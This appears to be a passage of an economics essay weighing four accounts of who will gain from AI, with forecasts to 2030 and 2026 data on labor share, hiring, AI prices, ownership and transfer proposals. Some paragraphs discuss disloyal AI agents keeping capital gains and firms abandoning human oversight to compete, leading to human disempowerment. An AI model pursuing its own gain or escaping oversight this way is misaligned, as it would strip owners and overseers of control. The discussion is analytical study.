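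Governments have some defenses against tax havens. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on American payments to foreign banks that hid American customers. But the threat worked because the American economy was so much larger than Switzerland's. A tax haven with a large robot workforce might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

The vote might also lose its value. In Acemoglu's account, strikers wanted the vote because a law would outlast their strike. If nobody could strike again, the elite would risk much less by taking the vote away. Kulveit and colleagues expect a less visible change, in which elections continue but AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and carry out the decisions, until citizens and even ministers have little influence on what happens.

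Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power by being "sufficient for destruction" even if they are no longer needed for production. They compare leverage to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now requires going to the gym. Their main example is a worker who could release an engineered virus, and they hope that some milder arrangement could give everyone a say. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that viruses threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to keep a dangerous population small and closely watched. This objection seems right, and Trammell and Patel don't describe the milder arrangement.

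The fourth premise is therefore unproven for countries that enter the transition with working elections. Voters there could tax the owners while voters still have leverage, and could own a large part of the capital by the time they lose that leverage. By Laine's count, though, only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

### The "permanent underclass"

Around 2025, people in the technology industry began to talk about a "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who owns little when AI takes over their work. Laine's chapter in *Intelligence Curse* argues that a gifted newcomer can beat a rich company today because money can't easily buy talent. Once money can buy any amount of superhuman AI labor, it says, newcomers will lose this advantage, and people who have capital at that point will keep their wealth. Many people concluded that they should join an AI lab and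 get rich while they still could.

The blogger Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that this won't save them. He expects owners to lose their position in two steps:

1. The state takes their property. Governments respect property today partly because managers and engineers would stop working hard if they expected confiscation. An AI system would work just as hard for its new owner. In a serious war, the government would therefore take the companies, and the shareholders would have no army to stop it.
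2. AI systems replace the people in the state. Human officials need sleep and decide slowly, so governments that leave more decisions to AI defeat those that don't.

Borretti admits that the first step depends on his belief that the rich have little political power of their own. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 partly supports him, but the government wanted to restrict the company's models, not own them, and it soon backed down. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to merge with the security state in public-private partnerships. Owners and officials might then rule together, and neither would need to expropriate the other.

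Rome's senators are a precedent for owners who defeated the people below them but later lost their own position. They built up huge estates, and fourth-century emperors bound many of the senators' tenants to the land. But senators had stopped commanding armies in the third century. By the eighth, military families and bishops ruled what had been the western empire, and the senatorial order was gone, although some of the new rulers were its descendants. For many of the tenants' descendants, the main change was that they paid rent to different landlords. The senators' fall took several centuries and a series of invasions, so it is weak evidence about the odds for today's shareholders, but it shows that a class that depends on soldiers to protect its property can lose the property to them.

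If the state expropriates the owners, the forecast that today's shareholders will win is wrong, but workers could still lose, as forecast. A class theorist might say that the officials who control the machines are the new owning class, which would fit Wright's emphasis on effective control, but she would have to say so before the expropriation.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that capital owners could lose out to AI systems even without war or confiscation. Investors would not understand the new businesses well enough to charge AI agents full value for their capital, so the agents would keep part of the gain and reinvest it, as manufacturers did when they rented land from aristocrats. One reader objected that this assumes AI agents want something for themselves. If every AI system worked loyally for its owner, the owner would keep the gain, as aristocrats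 in 1800 would have if their manufacturers had wanted only to enrich them.

The objection succeeds if engineers can build reliably loyal AI systems, which they can't yet do. Kulveit and colleagues think even loyal systems would not be enough, because companies that insist on human oversight will lose to companies that don't. Giving up oversight threatens owners' understanding of their businesses more than their income, since they would still receive dividends if the AI were loyal. But if owners hand over control to systems that aren't loyal, no human class will have won. The class account would then have failed completely, and the competition account would come closest to explaining the outcome, because each company and government would have given up control to keep up with its rivals.

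## What each account forecasts for AI's gains, and the data so far

Each of the four accounts implies a forecast for wages, prices and shareholdings by the end of 2030, which can be checked even if owners never lose control to disloyal AI systems. Some of the evidence is already available.

### Forecasts to 2030

Few published forecasts fit just one account. Krugman, who partly accepts the class argument, expects AI to slow wage growth without causing mass unemployment. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, he agrees with Wolf, a Financial Times columnist, that earlier fears of mass unemployment proved wrong because people found new ways to spend their incomes, which created new jobs. He worries more about who will get the gains. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026), he argues that America's extreme inequality will magnify the harm from AI, and contrasts today with the 1950s and 1960s,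 when incomes were much more equal.

Among institutional analysts, Acemoglu thinks AI will probably raise productivity slightly while labor's share of income falls, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The economist Joseph Stiglitz thinks the gains will spread only if institutions are strong enough to check concentrated private power, Fortune reports. The Washington think tank ITIF rejects forecasts of soaring inequality in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026), which offers a formula in which the economy grows with productivity. But the formula doesn't show how income will be distributed, which is the point in dispute.

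The most detailed forecast about pay comes from Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, who model an economy in which AI producers compete. It has three groups of workers:

- People whose work AI can do, such as translators. Their pay falls.
- People who build AI, such as machine learning engineers. Their pay rises faster than the economy grows.
- People who do neither, such as nurses. Their pay rises in line with the economy.

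As long as employers use both AI and translators, the two must cost the same for the same work. A translator's pay therefore equals the price of AI, which depends on what engineers earn and how much AI they produce. If engineers' pay is a share α of the cost of making AI, and A is productivity in AI production, the ratio of an engineer's pay to a translator's is proportional to A^(1/α). When α is one half, doubling A quadruples the ratio.

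The number of translators doesn't appear in this formula, so translators can't catch up with engineers by becoming scarce. This hurts anyone who relies on structural power, at least in jobs where AI is a perfect substitute. But the competitive model contains no data centers or other capital, so all income goes to workers and the model can't predict labor's share. Jackson and Kanik also consider a monopoly, which charges more for AI. AI then spreads more slowly, so translators lose less, but the economy produces less.

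In the table below, P marks forecasts that an account's proponents have made, and D marks forecasts derived from the account's premises. The P forecasts include those by Krugman, Acemoglu, and Jackson and Kanik, as well as Goldstein and Salib's forecast about imitation and the argument in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that labs will earn far less than they hope.

| Measure | Class | Institutions | Competition | Individual incentives |
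|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labor share | below 50% unless unions grow (D) | falls (P), but less in countries with broad wage bargaining (D) | changes little, because rivals compete extra profits away (D) | no clear forecast |
| Pay and hiring in exposed jobs | slower wage growth, no mass unemployment (P); union members do better (D) | smaller losses where workers have a legal say over technology (D) | pay falls for people AI replaces (P) | professions that can limit entry keep their pay (D) |
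| Price of a fixed level of AI ability | falls, but employers keep much of the saving (D) | falls fastest where the law allows copying (D) | keeps falling as rivals catch up (P) | falls unless two or three firms can hold it up (D) |
| Ownership of leading developers | present shareholders keep control (D) | public stakes carry votes where a legislature insists (D) | new firms displace some of today's leaders (D) | officials take stakes that help their careers (D) |
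| Access in poorer countries | wide use, little local ownership (D) | depends on schools, power supply and export rules (D) | catches up as prices fall (D) | companies give AI away to win users (D) |
| Transfers | small, unless workers mobilize (D) | come first where one majority can pass a law (D) | AI profits are too small to fund much (P) | companies defeat large taxes (D) |

Most economists have expected smaller changes than these debates suggest. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists saw a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, the median economist expected these changes if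 that happened:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.1% | 55% |
| Share of wealth owned by the richest tenth | – | 75% | 80% |

They attributed about half of the projected fall in employment by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of Americans last owned 80 percent of the country's wealth in 1939.

AI has advanced a lot since February 2026, so the same economists might now think rapid progress more likely. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. More news about AI's abilities may therefore do little to show which of the four accounts is right. Leading American economists polled in May 2026 were also unsure how AI would affect jobs (Chicago Booth, *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*,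 2026).

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what different rates of AI progress would mean by 2030. The paper comes from an institute that belongs to Anthropic. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total pay would still rise if the economy grew by more than a third. A sharp fall in labor's share by 2030 would therefore be evidence of how far AI had advanced as well as of who had power.

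### Labor's share so far

American workers received 52.8 percent of business output outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. An index of this share in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent. By a broader measure, employees' pay was 49.6 percent of all income in the economy that quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this broader share is below half.

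The class account expects this fall, but it began around 2001, long before modern AI. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives the share in early 2000 as 63.9 percent, and the Bureau's index implies that it was about 56 percent in 2017. The share fell by about 0.46 percentage points a year before 2017 and by about 0.38 a year afterward. Extending the earlier trend in 2017, with no assumptions about AI, would have produced a forecast of about 52 percent for mid-2026.

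Other accounts can also explain the decline. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. An institutional analyst can point to labor law, and a competition analyst to the growth of superstar firms. As an example with invented figures, if the class account had implied an 80 percent chance of a record low by 2026 and the competition account 60 percent, the record low would raise the odds of the class account relative to the competition account by a factor of only 1.33.

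Data from the last year are more suggestive. Labor's share fell by about 0.9 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, roughly twice the long-run pace. But the economist Joel Prakken argues that recent customs duties distort the figures. Suppose a company produces 100, pays its workers 55 and keeps 45. If it pays 3 in customs duties and raises its prices to cover them, its measured output rises to 103. Labor's share drops from 55 to 53.4 percent, although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. After correcting for this, Prakken finds no decline in labor's share since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

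His correction makes it hard to blame AI for the whole fall, but it doesn't explain why profits are so high. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter. The economist Gregory Daco told her that the underlying productivity gains came mostly from older automation, cost cutting and investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), similarly finds that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI.

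Daco also recalls that in the 1990s a few technology companies gained first, and wages rose later as cheaper software spread through the economy. If AI follows that pattern, labor's share should stop falling once ordinary companies use AI heavily, which most still don't, but if workers have less bargaining power than they did in the 1990s, it should keep falling. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, thinks labor's bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic, when employers were briefly desperate for staff.

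### Jobs and pay

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It treats AI only as a possible cause, and Daco notes that many companies overhired just after the pandemic.

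Job losses that come from reduced hiring are hard for unions to prevent, because a contract can protect people who already work somewhere, as the dockers' agreement of 1960 did, but not a graduate whom no company hires. This pattern also fits Krugman's forecast. International Business Times reported in early December that new claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades, so companies were dismissing few people even as white-collar hiring stayed weak.

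Researchers disagree about whether AI explains the weak hiring of young people. Karger and colleagues describe a study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether a young worker's employer used AI. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

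Pay is a more direct test of bargaining power. After inflation, average hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. A separate official index also showed real wages falling in that quarter, for the first time since 2022 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). But oil prices had pushed up inflation that spring and summer, so AI may explain little of the decline.

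Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is already holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). The sabotage in that headline, which workers can do without a union, resembles Noble's machinists turning down their speed dials. But contrary to Slok's view, a 2026 study by Davis, which Karger and colleagues also cite, found that wages in the most exposed sectors had not fallen, even though employment there had lagged. The young Americans in Brynjolfsson's study also worked in occupations where wages were rising. These findings count against Jackson and Kanik's forecast so far, unless companies are keeping experienced staff and not replacing them when they leave.

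Programmers adopted AI early, so they are a good group to watch. In July 2026 He and colleagues reported on 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. The study measured output, so it doesn't show whether the developers received any of the gain in higher pay.

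More code also doesn't necessarily benefit customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Customers may still be gaining from lower prices or better programs, which download counts don't measure.

### Prices and access

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford's 2025 AI Index estimated that the cheapest model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given ability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

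These figures support the competition account and are consistent with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the gains. They are weaker evidence against the other accounts, because even a monopolist might sell last year's model cheaply while charging a high price for the newest. Anthropic's high margin, earned mostly on recent models, fits that pattern. Inputs can also get more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips.

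Open-weight models limit prices more when they lag less behind the best models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind. A hospital that can wait that long can download a model and pay only for the computers that run it.

A smaller share of people use AI in poorer countries, even though many versions are free. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in poorer ones. Use had risen since the first half of the year by 1.8 percentage points in the richer countries and 1.0 in the poorer ones. The wider gap is evidence against the competition account over those six months, though use grew almost as fast proportionally in the poorer countries.

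Many people in poorer countries lack reliable electricity, a good internet connection or a model that works well in their language. These problems probably limited AI use more than price did, as an institutional analyst would expect. Free products still make a difference. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's free chatbot, two to four times as much as people elsewhere. That fits both the competition account and the forecast that companies will give AI away to win users.

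The class account's forecast for poorer countries concerns ownership, so wider use wouldn't settle it either. A Kenyan shopkeeper may save hours a week with a Chinese model, but if nobody in Kenya owns any part of the company that made it, the profits go abroad.

### Who owns the leading developers

A few founders and large technology companies control most of the leading developers. Shares that carry ten votes each give Larry Page and Sergey Brin just over half the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg about 60 percent of the votes in Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft received about 27 percent. Anthropic created a trust to elect most of its directors, and the trust's members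 have no financial stake in the company.

Several governments already own small parts of the AI industry. Norway's oil fund has more than 1 percent of Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and state investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought shares in private AI labs. No workers' movement fought for these stakes, and none is large enough to block a company's decisions. The class account predicts this, but any account would expect a fund that buys a small stake as an investment to get a veto only rarely.

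The American government's stakes in older companies are a better test of who gets blocking votes. In 2025 it took about 10 percent of Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. That year, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government also received a special share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants.

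Congress didn't write the terms of either deal, so the veto at US Steel counts against the institutional prediction that governments get blocking votes only where a legislature insists on them. The class account fits better, because the steelworkers' union had fought the sale for a year and a half, while Intel's American factories had no union. But the union wanted to stop the sale, not to give the president a veto. The government also had more leverage over US Steel than over Intel, because US Steel's foreign buyer needed government approval. The individual-incentive account also fits, since a president can win votes by saving a steel plant in Pennsylvania.

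### Proposals to share the gains

AI companies have said publicly that they should pay more tax. Amodei expects taxes on the companies and also "taxes on people like me", as Jackson and Kanik quote him. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, on corporate income or on lasting profits from AI. In July 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the economists' statement on AI, which called on institutions to "act now", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Supporting a tax in principle costs a company nothing, so its lobbying on a particular bill will be better evidence of what it wants.

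The public stakes under discussion would pay Americans very different amounts. Sanders's fund would pay each person $1,000 a year, or about 1.1 percent of GDP in total. If OpenAI gave the government 5 percent of its stock and that stake also yielded 5 percent a year, each American would get about $6 a year. If all the companies in Sanders's bill gave up 5 percent of their stock instead of half, the yearly payment would be about $100 a person.

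Economists prefer narrower measures than the public does:

| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in jobs at risk | 71.8% | also supportive |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists liked retraining best but gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. They expected it to add about 2.76 million people to the labor force by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly. A tax on computing power was less popular, and 45.9 percent opposed it.

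Jackson and Kanik show that the right tax depends on how far AI has advanced and on what the government wants to achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that it taxes engineers only enough to restore translators' old living standards. If translators have lost 5 and engineers earn 100, the tax rate is 5 percent. If the loss later grows to 20 and engineers' income to 200, the rate rises to 10 percent. Once the loss is 30 and engineers' income is 600, the rate is back to 5 percent. But if the government wants translators to gain as much from AI as everyone else, the rate has to keep rising.

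A tax on an AI monopoly's profits would at first raise too little to compensate the people AI replaces, so the government would also need to tax engineers. Later, the profits would be large enough on their own. In this model, a government that waits for AI companies to become very profitable before helping anyone would therefore act late.

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a public AI fund nor a special tax on AI companies' profits. Washington had adopted two smaller measures that share some of the gains:

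- The tax law of July 2025 gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 in a stock index fund. At about 3.6 million births a year, this costs roughly 0.01 percent of GDP. The children will gain if AI companies raise the value of the stock market, but they get no control over any company.
- In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips, which lets the government take a cut of some of Nvidia's sales to China. The president did this without a new law, and the money goes into the general budget.

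All four accounts can explain why the large proposals have failed so far. The small measures fit the individual-incentive account, because each gave politicians something to advertise and provoked little resistance from the AI companies. But the class account also predicts small transfers where workers haven't mobilized, so we can tell the two apart only if Congress considers a large transfer.

### Where the accounts differ most

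Several accounts expect both the American labor share and the price of older AI capabilities to fall, so neither measure will do much to tell the accounts apart in 2030. The accounts differ more on pay in occupations exposed to AI and on large transfers. The thresholds below are judgments, but setting them now keeps forecasters from moving them after seeing the results.

| Account | Pay in the most exposed fifth of occupations, 2026 to 2030: evidence against the account | Transfers by 2030: evidence against the account |
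|---|---|---|
| Class | union members' pay grows less than 2 percentage points more than that of non-members in similar jobs | the US enacts AI transfers above 0.5% of GDP, about $165 billion a year, without strikes or a mass movement |
| Institutions | exposed workers lose as much ground in countries with broad wage bargaining as in the US | the US enacts such transfers before any rich country where one majority can pass them |
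| Competition | real pay is no lower than in 2026 in jobs that AI does well and cheaply | leading developers earn more than 1% of GDP in profit for three years, enough to fund large transfers |
| Individual incentives | licensed professions do no better than equally exposed jobs that anyone may enter | Congress enacts such transfers although all the leading AI companies spend heavily to stop them |

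On pay, the class and institutional accounts are the hardest pair to tell apart, because countries with strong unions usually also have laws that protect bargaining. France is an exception. Only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly everyone because the government extends them to whole industries. In Sweden, about two thirds of employees belong to a union. If the pay of French workers exposed to AI keeps up with other workers' pay as well as it does in Sweden, legal coverage is probably protecting them. If it falls behind as far as the pay of exposed Americans without a union, the law did little to protect them without an organized workforce.
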